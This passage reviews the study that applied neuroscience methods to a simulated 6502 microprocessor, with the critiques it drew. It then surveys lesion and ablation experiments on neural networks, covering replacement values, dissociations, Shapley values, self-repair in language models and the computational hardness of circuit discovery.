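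Designed and grown systems may also differ less than the essayist suggests. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena in terms of neuron activity*, argues that natural selection favours brains that can learn something new without disturbing what they already know. Engineers face the same problem when they add a feature to a computer, and in both cases this favours modules. The need to save resources pushes both kinds of system the other way, towards sharing parts between functions. If Coward is right, brains have some of the separation that the essayist finds only in machines.

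A 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns raises the question of whether the brain has anything like a layer of software. This matters for the lesion experiment because the games' programs were stored outside the processor. If a brain stores what it has learned in the same connections that do the processing, a lesion damages both at once, and a part could plausibly be dedicated to one behaviour. The "Donkey Kong transistor" is a good example of how a lesion result can mislead, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in brains.

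The argument about layers therefore makes the tuning-curve and lesion results weaker evidence of how those methods would perform on the brain. It weakens the other results much less. For example, an unrecorded common source can make Granger causality analysis misleading in any system, designed or evolved.

### Three games as the only tasks

Starting a video game uses many of the processor's functions at once. Jonas and Kording describe the games as the chip's natural behaviour, and chose them partly because neuroscientists were becoming more interested in natural behaviour. They concede that their lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running.

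Suppose a researcher runs two short programs that are identical except that one adds two numbers and the other only copies the first. Some lesions will break the first program but not the second. The transistors they disable must belong to the adder, or to the circuits that bring it into use or carry its result. Most transistors that generate the clock signal will be ruled out, because both programs need them. The experiment will still only locate a function, but one that the chip really has. It uses the same lesioning method as the study, so the false impression of game-specific transistors came largely from the choice of tasks.

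Jonas and Kording are right that nobody can make a brain perform one operation by itself, but brain researchers usually try to find two tasks that differ as little as possible, then look for parts of the brain that matter to one and not to the other. The study included no such pair, and its three video games differed more than the tasks brain researchers usually compare.

However, a researcher can only design two programs that differ by a single addition if they already know that addition is one of the chip's operations. Brain researchers have to guess what the basic operations are, and two tasks that seem to differ by one step may differ by many in the brain. Controlled programs would have shown what lesions can reveal to a researcher who already has the right concepts, while the video games are closer to the situation of one who does not have them yet.

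Playing the games, rather than just starting them, might not have helped much. Jonas and Kording point out that the player's input would have been only a joystick and a few switches. They compare this to the simple reaching tasks that dominate research on movement.

### Methods used one at a time

Working neuroscientists rarely rely on one analysis, and many begin with a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check on the naive use of common methods. They used tools that graduate students learn in courses, and acknowledge that newer ones might add some insight. The blog cortexdump suggests that the criticism is less damaging for researchers trying to answer a specific biological question, because they have to think about what the activity is for.

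Testing a hypothesis could have corrected at least one of the errors in the analysis of the chip. A researcher might suspect from a transistor's tuning curve that it sets the brightness of the picture. If so, forcing the transistor on should change the brightness without affecting the rest of the game. This prediction would probably have failed for the tuned transistors that Jonas and Kording illustrated, and the researcher would then have dropped the idea.

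But a wrong hypothesis can also pass its test. A researcher who guessed that the chip has parts for particular games would predict that some lesions stop only one game. In the experiment, 186 transistors fit this prediction. The mistake would be discovered only if someone thought of another explanation and tried more programs. Lindsay warns that complex systems are hard to understand but easy to find stories in. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who observed that the pleasure of understanding something often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding it.

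The study therefore shows that some standard analyses do not lead to the right explanation by themselves. It does not show that neuroscientists would fail if they could use all their methods, combine the results and plan new experiments on the chip. It was still reasonable to test the analyses alone, because anyone who hopes that larger data sets will explain the brain is relying on the analyses to supply the ideas.

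### What counts as understanding a circuit

Jonas and Kording took their standard of understanding from computer architecture, which explains how parts such as registers and adders make up a general-purpose computer. This made the results easy to check, because computer science students learn the correct answer. But a brain may not have an explanation of that form, and a less complete one can still be useful. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger accepts that neuroscience is very far from fully understanding the brain, but objects to treating understanding as all or nothing.

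For example, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) notes that clinicians already implant electrodes in the brain's reward network, a set of regions involved in desire and motivation, to treat severe depression, addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. They do this without knowing what the regions compute.

Gurushankar and Grover propose a rival standard based on Lazebnik's idea that understanding a device means being able to fix it. They reject two simpler tests. The first is whether someone can replace a circuit with an artificial one that gives the same outputs, which shows knowledge of what the circuit does but not how it does it. The second is whether someone can simulate every component, which people can do for artificial networks without understanding them.

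Their definition works as follows. An analyst receives a full description of a system C and a list of target behaviours F₁, F₂ and so on. Each target Fₚ is a set of input-output relationships that are all equally acceptable. The analyst has to write a program no longer than M bits. Given the number p of a target, the program must return

Z = the smallest set of interventions that gives C a behaviour in Fₚ, if |Z| ≤ L

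and report that there is no solution if more than L interventions would be necessary. One intervention changes what a single node of the system computes at a single moment. The program may also try out up to Q sets of interventions on the system before it answers. A strict limit on M prevents the analyst from simply storing a table of all the answers. The demand for the smallest set prevents the analyst from replacing the whole system with a new one.

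In one example, a message travels from corner to corner along the diagonal of an N × N grid of nodes, and the task is to redirect it to any other node. Someone who has noticed the diagonal can write a very short program that finds a shortest path from the diagonal to the target node and changes the nodes on that path. The program has to store little more than the target's two coordinates, so its length grows only with log N. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 nodes, the coordinates take about 20 bits, while a table listing the answer for each target would need roughly a million entries.

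Another example shows why a map of influences is not enough. The nucleus accumbens, a region of the reward network, contains a "hotspot" that promotes the response to addictive stimuli and a "coldspot" that reduces it. Call their signals H and C. Suppose that the region sends the signal H − C to one part of the frontal cortex, and either H − C or H/C to another. In both versions, a stronger hotspot raises the output and a stronger coldspot lowers it, so a diagram of which region excites or inhibits which would look the same. Now suppose a surgeon wants both outputs to equal (1 − γ)H, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If both outputs are differences, the surgeon needs

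C = γH

and can achieve this with one intervention at the common source of the coldspot's signals. If the second output is a ratio, it needs

C = 1/(1 − γ)

instead. The two outputs then require different values of C, and the surgeon may have to intervene in two places. The example is invented, but neuroscientists do not know what functions the real regions compute.

Most of the chip results would fail by this standard too. Suppose the target behaviour is that the processor subtracts whenever a program tells it to add. An engineer who knows the arithmetic unit could work out a short list of changes, but the brightness curves, the regional rhythms and the correlations between transistors would not help find it. The lesion results do a little better, because they identify transistors that can be disabled to stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running. This practical knowledge doesn't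 count under the standard from computer architecture. But the lesion results are a table of separate outcomes, which the limit on M is meant to exclude, and they can't be used to work out which transistors to disable for a new game.

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no procedure can meet their standard for every system if the nodes can store infinitely many values. Such systems can simulate any computer program. A procedure that always found the smallest set of interventions would also show when that set is empty, and so could determine whether any given program already has a certain behaviour. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can do this for all programs. Gurushankar and Grover's proof covers the case in which the analyst's program cannot test its answers on the system (Q = 0).

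The proof does not excuse the methods' failure on the microprocessor, because the problem is solvable in principle if the nodes can store only a finite number of values, and each transistor in the simulation is either on or off. It is less clear whether the proof applies to brains, because that depends on how one models a neuron. Gurushankar and Grover call their model crude, since even single cells can behave in extremely complex ways.

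Coward defends a standard close to the original one. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, with less detail at the higher levels, rather than following all its transistors at once. They can translate what happens at one level into what happens at the next. Coward thinks this is possible because every level uses the same two kinds of operation, instructions and the reading or writing of data. Models at different scales would not meet this standard without a way to translate between them.

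Coward proposes that the brain uses two other kinds of operation, detecting a condition and recommending a behaviour. For example, the sight of a dog, its movements and the presence of a companion can together form a condition. The brain then weighs several recommended behaviours, such as warning the companion. On this account, the cortex mainly detects conditions, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, mainly handle recommendations. Coward contrasts this account with models that treat all the neurons in a group as nearly identical. These models have reproduced the electrical activity of seizures and anaesthesia, but no specific cognitive process. Similarly, differential equations can describe how heat flows through a computer but not how the computer displays a letter.

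Support for these two kinds of operation comes largely from Coward's own earlier work, and other accounts of the brain do not rely on them. The proposal also assumes that brains have levels that translate neatly into each other, which the essayist doubts. If they do not, the standard Jonas and Kording used may be impossible to meet for a brain, and failing to meet it would be weak evidence against the methods. The choice of standard matters less for the chip, because the adders and the decoder exist. An analysis that shows no sign of them has missed something important, whether the aim is to explain the chip or to modify it.

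### Trained networks as the alternative

Lindsay agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial systems, but she prefers trained networks to chips. In her view, a test system only has to satisfy the assumptions built into the method, even if it doesn't work like a brain. Two animals of different species may solve a task in different ways, and a good method should reveal how each does it.

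Networks satisfy many of these assumptions because they resemble brains in basic respects. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for image recognition, have a design based on two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. After training on object recognition, they can predict some of the activity recorded in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Lindsay adds that many neuroscientists already think of a brain area as a collection of simple input-output devices whose connections determine what the area does. Methods based on that picture should suit a network better than a chip.

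This argument does not cover all the methods that Jonas and Kording used. Lindsay acknowledges that rhythms and local field potentials would be difficult to reproduce properly in artificial networks. Most networks also have no internal noise, so researchers studying how noise is shared between neurons would have to add it, and the results would depend on how they did so. A purely feedforward network does not have activity that develops over time by itself. The simulated chip does, so it may be the more useful test for analyses of rhythms.

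Lindsay's most unusual claim is that not knowing the correct answer is an advantage. Developers normally test a method on data whose structure they know, to check that the method finds it. She sees two dangers in this. Researchers who know the answer can use that knowledge to reach it and then credit the method. People also tend to build test data with simple structures, so they end up with methods that find the simple mechanisms they expected. A method that reveals a mechanism nobody had thought of has passed a much harder test. She proposes checking such a discovery with further experiments on the network, whose success depends on whether the discovery is right.

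The chip study gives some support to the first worry, since Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock among their six components only because they already had its signal.

The same finding also shows why a known answer is useful. Suppose a researcher who knew nothing about the chip had found the clock component and tested it by stopping the clock. The processor would have stopped, confirming the discovery, but the researcher would not have learned that the decoder and the adders were still missing from the explanation. Experiments can show that a claim is correct without showing how much it leaves out. Judging that requires the complete answer, and Wang and Kording's later test on the same chip depended on having it.

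Jonas and Kording argue more broadly for testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. They say that scientific fields often do well when people can measure how well a project is doing, and that a method which fails on a simple processor is unlikely to work on a brain. Lindsay would reply that the processor may violate the method's assumptions. That is possible for tuning curves, but the reply is weaker for correlation and Granger causality, which people apply to all sorts of time series.

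A chip certainly has a short explanation, but a network might not, and a method that found nothing in such a network would not be at fault. Lindsay accepts that some networks may have no satisfying explanation, but she expects researchers to find at least a description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations.

### How later authors use the case

The study has become a standard example well beyond neuroscience. *A dynamical perspective* (2024), an article on how cells regulate their genes, uses it as an analogy for single-cell biology, which has a great deal of data but often lacks a satisfying account of the mechanisms. The article recommends recording how gene activity changes over time and making large numbers of targeted interventions. This may be good advice for biologists, but it does not follow from the chip study, because Jonas and Kording already had recordings of every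 transistor over time and could intervene on any of them.

Coward cites the study to support the claim that the techniques generally used on brains have little value for understanding computers. That claim is broader than the study's result, which comes from applying a limited set of methods in a simple way while three games started up. Recent papers on artificial intelligence, including *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), also cite the study.

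In the preprint *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) goes much further, using the chip to argue that current methods for interpreting AI systems make the same mistake as the neuroscience methods. Seol names three: attention maps, which show which parts of the input a language model draws on at each point; probing classifiers, small programs trained to read information out of a network's activations; and activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another and watches how the output changes. Seol describes all three as ways of laying correlations over a system, which is wrong for activation patching because it is an intervention. Jonas and Kording did not test any of the three, and the chip results alone cannot show whether the methods work on trained networks.

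Seol also misreports one of the results, writing in the preprint that Granger causality mapped the flow of information between transistors but never recovered functional blocks such as the decoder and the registers. Jonas and Kording actually applied the method to averaged signals from five regions, which they had chosen because they knew which blocks were there, so it could not have discovered the blocks.

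Seol also argues that if the chip, with 3,510 transistors, is hard to interpret, then the 2020 language model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, must be even harder. But this compares the units of one system with the connection strengths of the other, and it assumes that size determines how hard a system is to interpret. If the essayist is right about gradual training, a large trained network could be easier to interpret in some respects than a small designed chip.

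Seol concludes that researchers need a theory of which structures perform which functions, and proposes to base it on cytoarchitecture, the arrangement of cells in different areas of the cortex. Jonas and Kording also wanted better theories, but their study does not support basing them on anatomy. They point out that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas, and that even an agreed division would not show how each area's output depends on its input.

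## What does removing a part of a neural network show about that part?

The lesion results on the chip were misleading partly because Jonas and Kording tested whole games and forced transistors on instead of removing them. Researchers who lesion a trained network also have to choose what to test and how to disable a part. Unlike a surgeon, however, they can restore each part exactly before disabling the next.

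### How a lesion experiment works

Most recent experiments study transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block of artificial units. The experimenter can remove a single unit, a head or a whole layer, chosen at random, by its position or by what it responds to.

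To remove a part of a network, an experimenter has to replace its output, because the later parts still need some number as input. The usual replacements are zero, the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on another input chosen at random. Researchers call the last option resampling.

Setting a unit's activation to zero and setting it to its average can give opposite results. Suppose a unit's activation a always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and a later unit computes f(a − 4), where f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The later unit normally outputs something between 0.9 and 1.1. Setting a to zero gives f(−4) = 0, which silences the later unit, while setting a to its average of 5 gives 1, which is within the normal range. Zeroing tests whether the network relies on the unit's usual level, while averaging tests whether it relies on how the unit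 varies from one input to the next. This unit hardly varies, so it carries little information, but a researcher who only used zeroing would call it important.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) note in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that critics of zeroing consider zero a somewhat arbitrary value that can misrepresent what a part does in the working network. Averages can be just as unnatural. A unit that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 5, which it never produces. Resampling uses only values that the part really produces, but it feeds the network information about the wrong input, so the result mixes the effect of losing a signal with the effect of adding a false one.

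The experimenter also has to decide which behaviour to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested small language models that write out their reasoning on school mathematics problems before they answer. Mishra replaced each attention head's output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose, where

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct token)

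averaged over a chosen set of tokens. When that set was the final answer, the loss was close to zero to begin with, because the models had already stated the answer in their reasoning and only had to copy it. A head could matter a great deal to the reasoning and barely register on this measure. Mishra then removed the 40 or so lowest-ranked of the 336 heads in two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower in one model and 32.2 points lower in the other when the ranking came from the answer than when it came from the reasoning. Two larger models, which Mishra tested with fewer repeats, gave no clear result.

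Removing any large enough part of a network will damage it, so the experimenter needs to know what happens when random parts of the same size are removed. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed the single highest-ranked head from one of the small models, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. Removing a random head from an early layer changed accuracy by less than five points in each of three tries. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing the top head cut accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, but removing one of the three random heads alone also lowered it by 45.4 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from either test and recommends a comparison with 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers.

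### Single and double dissociations

Measuring several behaviours lets a researcher look for dissociations. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, a lesion of one part impairs the first ability and spares the second, while a lesion of a different part does the opposite. Language is the textbook case of a double dissociation. Typically, damage towards the front of the left side of the brain makes speech slow and laboured but leaves comprehension fairly good, while damage further back leaves speech fluent but impairs comprehension.

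Neuropsychologists value double dissociations because a single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. Suppose two tasks use the same resource, and one needs 40% of it and the other 80%. Any lesion that leaves 60% will abolish the harder task and spare the easier one, even though no part is specific to either task. No lesion of that resource could abolish the easier task and spare the harder one, so finding that pattern too rules out this explanation.

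Sometimes removing one part of a network impairs one task but not another, and removing a second part does the reverse. This pattern, called a double dissociation, does not prove that the parts are specialised for those tasks. In the 6502 microprocessor, removing some transistors disables Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing others does the reverse, although the chip has no parts for particular games.

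Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, looked for dissociations in networks that find objects in photographs. Such a network has to draw a box around each object and say what the object is, and the team scored the two abilities separately. For the boxes they used a measure that compares the predicted box with the true one:

gIoU = I/U − (E − U)/E

Here I is the area where the two boxes overlap, U is the total area they cover, and E is the area of the smallest box that encloses both. A perfect match scores 1. The names were scored with F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

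The team lesioned three networks, DETR and its two successors DDETR and DINO. In each component they set 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the weights to zero, using 100 random selections of weights at each level. Before lesioning, DETR scored 70.35% for boxes and 85.17% for names. The table gives the changes in percentage points with half of a component's weights set to zero, or the largest change where the team reported that instead.

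| Lesioned component of DETR | What it does | Boxes | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | Builds up a description of the image | −39 | −29 |
| Decoder cross-attention | Fetches information from that description | −26 | Stable until the highest level |
| Query embeddings | Give each candidate detection its starting values | −9 | About −5 |
| Decoder self-attention | Lets candidate detections exchange information | Minimal change | Slight improvement |

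Moderate damage to the cross-attention produced a single dissociation, in which the boxes got worse but the names did not. No component showed the reverse, a large loss in naming with the boxes spared, so drawing boxes may simply be the more fragile ability. Hütten and colleagues had predicted that boxes would suffer more. The scoring may add to the difference, because the naming score leaves out detections that match no real object. If a damaged network no longer locates the difficult objects, its score for naming the rest could stay the same or even rise. Comparisons between components also need care, because damaging half of a large component affects more weights than damaging half of a small one.

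The encoder result contradicted the team's expectations. DETR's developers had removed the whole encoder before training, and the finished network lost only 3.9 points on a standard detection measure. The two experiments used different measures and also tested different kinds of dependence. A network that never had an encoder can learn to work without one, so a lesion after training shows only how much the trained network has come to depend on the encoder it has.

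In DINO, a lesion after training did predict what the network could learn to do without. Completely erasing one set of learned starting values left the box score unchanged and raised the naming score by 1.15 points. Hütten and colleagues then trained a DINO without these values. It scored 81.08% for boxes and 86.9% for names, compared with 81.63% and 85.45% for a version that had them.

### Backup parts and Shapley values

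A lesion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another part may have done the same job. For example, a network's output might be correct only if part C works and at least one of parts A and B works. Removing C makes the output wrong, but removing A or B alone doesn't. Someone who lesioned one part at a time would conclude that A and B do nothing, even though removing both makes the output wrong.

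Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players, give A and B some credit. The idea is to build the network up from nothing, adding one part at a time, and to note how much the performance improves when each part arrives. The answer depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

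The sum runs over all n! orderings of the n parts. S is the set of parts before part i in the ordering, and V is the performance of a network with only the parts in the brackets. Three parts have six orderings, and in each ordering a single part turns a failing network into a working one.

| Order of adding the parts | Part that makes the network work |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
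| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. The values always add up to the performance of the whole network, here 1. Parts that contribute equally get equal values, and a part that never helps gets zero.

Shapley values still do not show that A and B are backups for each other. Imagine a second network in which C simply adds 2/3 to the score, A adds 1/6 and B adds 1/6. Its Shapley values are identical, but removing A alone costs it 1/6, and removing A and B costs exactly the sum of the two separate losses. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to lesion the pair and calculate

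interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

which is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, give the same warning about their own method, which is based on Shapley values: individual contributions alone do not reveal redundancy.

They applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends every token to two of them. Testing every ordering of the model's 256 experts is impossible, so the team sampled 1,000 orderings, which still took just under nine days on one graphics processor. In the example with three parts, 1,000 random orderings would estimate A's value of 0.167 with a standard error of about 0.012. That is accurate enough to distinguish A from C, but too coarse to rank hundreds of parts with nearly equal values.

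One expert in Mixtral's first layer stood out on arithmetic, recognising languages and naming capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues also tested the expert rankings for arithmetic on school mathematics problems that they had not used to calculate them. Mixtral solved about 65% of these problems with all its experts. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered its accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Without the 40 highest-ranked experts, it solved none. The ranking therefore also worked on a new task, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the original tasks.

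How much a network relies on a few parts also depends on its training. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, some of them with a penalty on large weights. When they removed the 40 most important units from each network, the networks trained with the penalty did no better than guessing, while those trained without it still got about half the digits right.

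Shapley values have a drawback besides computing time. Most of the networks in the calculation lack a large share of their parts, and a network with half its experts missing may behave nothing like the intact one. Removing 40 well-chosen experts was enough to reduce Mixtral's score on the mathematics problems to zero. Many of the random combinations may therefore fail whether or not a given expert is present, in which case they provide no information about that expert.

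### Compensation in finches and in language models

In the cases so far, the backup part was already working before the damage, but a system can also change in response to damage. In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and co-workers reported an example in zebra finches, which learn a courtship song. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another, HVC, which helps to produce the song. When the researchers silenced Nif temporarily, the song deteriorated badly, but when they destroyed Nif permanently, the song recovered by itself within days. The temporary silencing alone would have suggested that the bird needs Nif to sing. The sudden loss of input had disturbed HVC, and the song came back as HVC's activity returned to normal. The team found the same mismatch in rats, where briefly switching off the motor cortex disrupted a learned skill that recovers after permanent damage to the area.

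Language models can compensate within a single run, although their weights do not change. Earlier studies had found cases of this in narrow tasks or after the removal of whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it after lesions of single attention heads on ordinary text, in models including GPT-2, Llama-7B and the Pythia family. They worked with the logit, the score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Since each head adds its output to the residual stream, one can calculate how much of the correct token's logit comes straight from that head. Rushing and Nanda call this the head's direct effect. If nothing later in the network reacts to the lesion, the logit should fall by exactly that amount. They measured the difference:

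self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, though it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. Some repair occurred even for heads in a model's last layer, where only a final rescaling step followed them.

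That rescaling step, layer normalisation, divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S drops to a lower value S′ and everything else in the stream counts for more. The logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. With a ratio of 1.05, it would rise by about 0.2. No other part has taken over the head's work in either case, although the first result makes it seem that more than half of the head's contribution was compensated for, and the second makes the head appear harmful.

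The replacement value affects how often the rescaling boosts the remaining signals. On the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model contributed most, this happened 100% of the time after zeroing, 98.75% after averaging and 90.66% after resampling. Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the rescaling fixed during a lesion or avoiding zeroing. As a rough indication, they estimate that the rescaling accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

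Some of the remaining repair comes from units that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such units often accounted for much of the repair, and that the units differed from text to text.

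They also discuss a more speculative explanation, that several heads may be able to do the same job. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and signals that it is done. If that head is removed, a later one still detects the need and does the job instead. This fits an earlier finding that backup heads take over when researchers remove the heads that normally copy a name to the end of a sentence. It does not fit the finding that some heads with very basic jobs did not seem to have any backup.

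In the finches, silencing Nif also disrupted HVC, a healthy area, which made Nif look more important for singing than it is. Removing a head from a language model can make the head look less important than its direct effect, because the rest of the network offsets the loss. In both cases, the measured change includes the intact parts' reaction to a signal they do not normally receive. Replacing a part's output with its average is meant to prevent the kind of disruption that HVC had to recover from.

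The error in language models is tolerable for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the others, so a researcher who only wants to identify the heads involved in a task will still find them despite partial repair. A lesion study is most likely to misclassify heads of borderline importance.

### Effects too small to measure

Lesions become less informative as the parts get smaller. Mishra also tried to measure the importance of single feed-forward units in a model with 250,880 of them. Removing a unit changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, which changes the probability of a typical token by about 0.0024%. To find the smallest effect the method could detect, Mishra made a sham change of about the size of the computer's rounding errors. The sham change moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times the median effect of removing a unit.

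Mishra then ranked the units by importance separately on each half of the data and checked whether the two rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Units removed together | Agreement between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

With more than 100 units, the agreement stayed above 0.8. In this model, the measured importance of a single unit to reasoning would have reflected noise, but a finding about a hundred units could be reproduced on new data.

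Adding up the effects of removing single units did not predict the effect of removing them together. For 50 groups of 100 units, Mishra compared the sum of the individual effects with the effect of removing the whole group. The sum was negative for every group, which predicts a lower loss, but removing the group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. Mishra concludes that the effects of single units cancel out. The evidence for this is weaker than for the lack of agreement, because a consistent error of 0.00001 in each individual estimate would shift the sum for a group by 0.001. The estimates came from a quick approximation to real lesions that had failed Mishra's accuracy check for single units. All these measurements on units come from one family of models.

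A unit can have no measurable effect of its own and still carry a signal that the network needs. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a small language model with 125 million parameters in which some units have a readable form, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001. Oskin then removed the distinction itself from the output of the whole layer. The output is a list of numbers x, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions, and the distinction corresponds to a direction u in that space (a list of the same length, scaled so that u·u = 1). The lesion replaces x with

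x′ = x − (x·u)u

which takes away everything that any unit has contributed along u and leaves the rest. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. A direction for the boundaries between sentences gave a ratio of 228. If a thousand units each supply a thousandth of a signal, removing one of them leaves 99.9% of it, but removing the direction leaves none.

The ratios may exaggerate the importance of these directions. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually carries little of the layer's activity, so removing any direction that carries a lot is likely to do more harm, whatever it represents. A fairer comparison would use other directions that carry as much activity. However, Oskin reports that the damage was concentrated in the expected places, at function words in one case and at sentence boundaries in the other, which a general disturbance would not explain.

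Oskin found the pattern of parts A and B at a larger scale too. Removing the readable units from the first layer alone raised the loss by 2.23, so the probability of the correct token fell to about a ninth of what it had been. Removing them from any single deeper layer made little difference. Removing them from all the layers at once raised the loss by 5.16, more than the total of about 3.5 from removing them one layer at a time. Removing an equal number of ordinary units at random raised it by 4.63, so removing that many units of any kind would have caused most of the damage. Early in training, the increases had been 3.20 for the readable units and 1.11 for the random ones.

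### How many lesions would a full answer take?

Lesions of pairs and larger groups can reveal backups, but the number of groups grows very quickly. For the 3,510 transistors of the 6502, there are

3,510 × 3,509 / 2 ≈ 6.2 million pairs

3,510 × 3,509 × 3,508 / 6 ≈ 7.2 billion triples

At one second per test, testing every pair would take 71 days and every triple 228 years. The number of possible groups has 1,057 digits. Sampling 1,000 orderings to estimate Shapley values would take about 3.5 million tests, fewer than testing every pair, but would only produce averages.

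Instead of testing every group, an experimenter could use each result to choose the next lesion. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) asked whether such a strategy could always succeed. He considered an animal that performs one behaviour, and an experimenter who knows its connectome and can silence any set of neurons. A set is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all the other neurons are silent, and vital if silencing it always abolishes the behaviour. A sufficient or vital set is minimal if it contains no smaller set of the same kind. In the network with parts A, B and C, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal vital sets are {C} and {A, B}. Ramaswamy posed six questions about these sets, including how to find the smallest sufficient set and how to count the minimal vital sets of a given size.

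Ramaswamy proved that each question is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, a group for which nobody has found a fast general method. His proofs turn any problem in that group into a neural circuit, so that a fast way to answer the question about the circuit would also solve the original problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP. Ramaswamy concludes that some circuits require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. However, P ≠ NP only rules out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of that number, such as its square or cube, and the exponential claim needs a stronger assumption. This makes little difference to an experimenter. Ramaswamy estimates that most animals have more neurons than seconds to live, so at one experiment per second there isn't enough time to silence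 each neuron even once.

These worst-case results show that no strategy works quickly for every possible circuit. They leave open whether any particular brain is one of the hard ones, and brains may have regularities that make the search easier.

Adolfi and colleagues do not think that results about Ramaswamy's abstract circuits carry over to artificial networks, so they analysed networks of ordinary artificial units directly and found many of the same difficulties. Even for a single input, finding a sufficient set no larger than a given size is NP-hard. Making the network shallower does not generally remove the difficulty, and for many of the questions they studied, no quick method is guaranteed to come close to the right answer.

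Adolfi and colleagues show that a less ambitious task is easy: finding a sufficient set that includes at least one part known to be indispensable to it, though the set may also contain parts it does not need. Suppose the parts are removed one after another, in any order. The behaviour is present at the start and gone at the end, so at some point the removal of a single part must destroy it. The experimenter can find such a point by testing the network with half of the parts removed, and then repeatedly halving the stretch in which the behaviour disappears. With 3,510 parts this takes about 12 tests. In the network with a backup, if the order is A, B, C, the network still works without A but fails when B is also removed. This shows that {B, C} is a sufficient set and that B is indispensable to it, which lesions of single parts would never have revealed.

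## Does what a unit responds to tell you what it is for?

Researchers can lesion only a tiny fraction of the possible groups of units, so they often choose which ones to test by looking at what the units respond to. However, a network may not need a unit that is active only for pictures of dogs in order to recognise dogs. Inferring a unit's function from its responses failed on the 6502 microprocessor, where transistors tuned to the brightness of the on-screen picture had jobs that were not directly related to it. In a trained network, researchers can check whether a unit's responses reflect its function by measuring them and then removing the unit.

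### Measuring a tuning curve

To measure a tuning curve in a brain, an experimenter places a fine electrode next to a neuron, shows the animal a stimulus such as a bar of light at a certain angle, and counts the spikes. The count varies from one presentation to the next, so the experimenter shows each angle s many times. With K presentations of T seconds each, and spike counts n₁ to n_K, the average response is

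r(s) = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K) / (K · T)

A neuron that fires an average of 12 spikes in half a second has a rate of 24 spikes per second. In many neurons, the variance of the spike count roughly equals its mean, in which case ten presentations would give this rate with a standard error of about 2 spikes per second. Plotting r(s) against the angle gives the tuning curve. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped the responses of single neurons in the cat's visual cortex from 1959 onwards.

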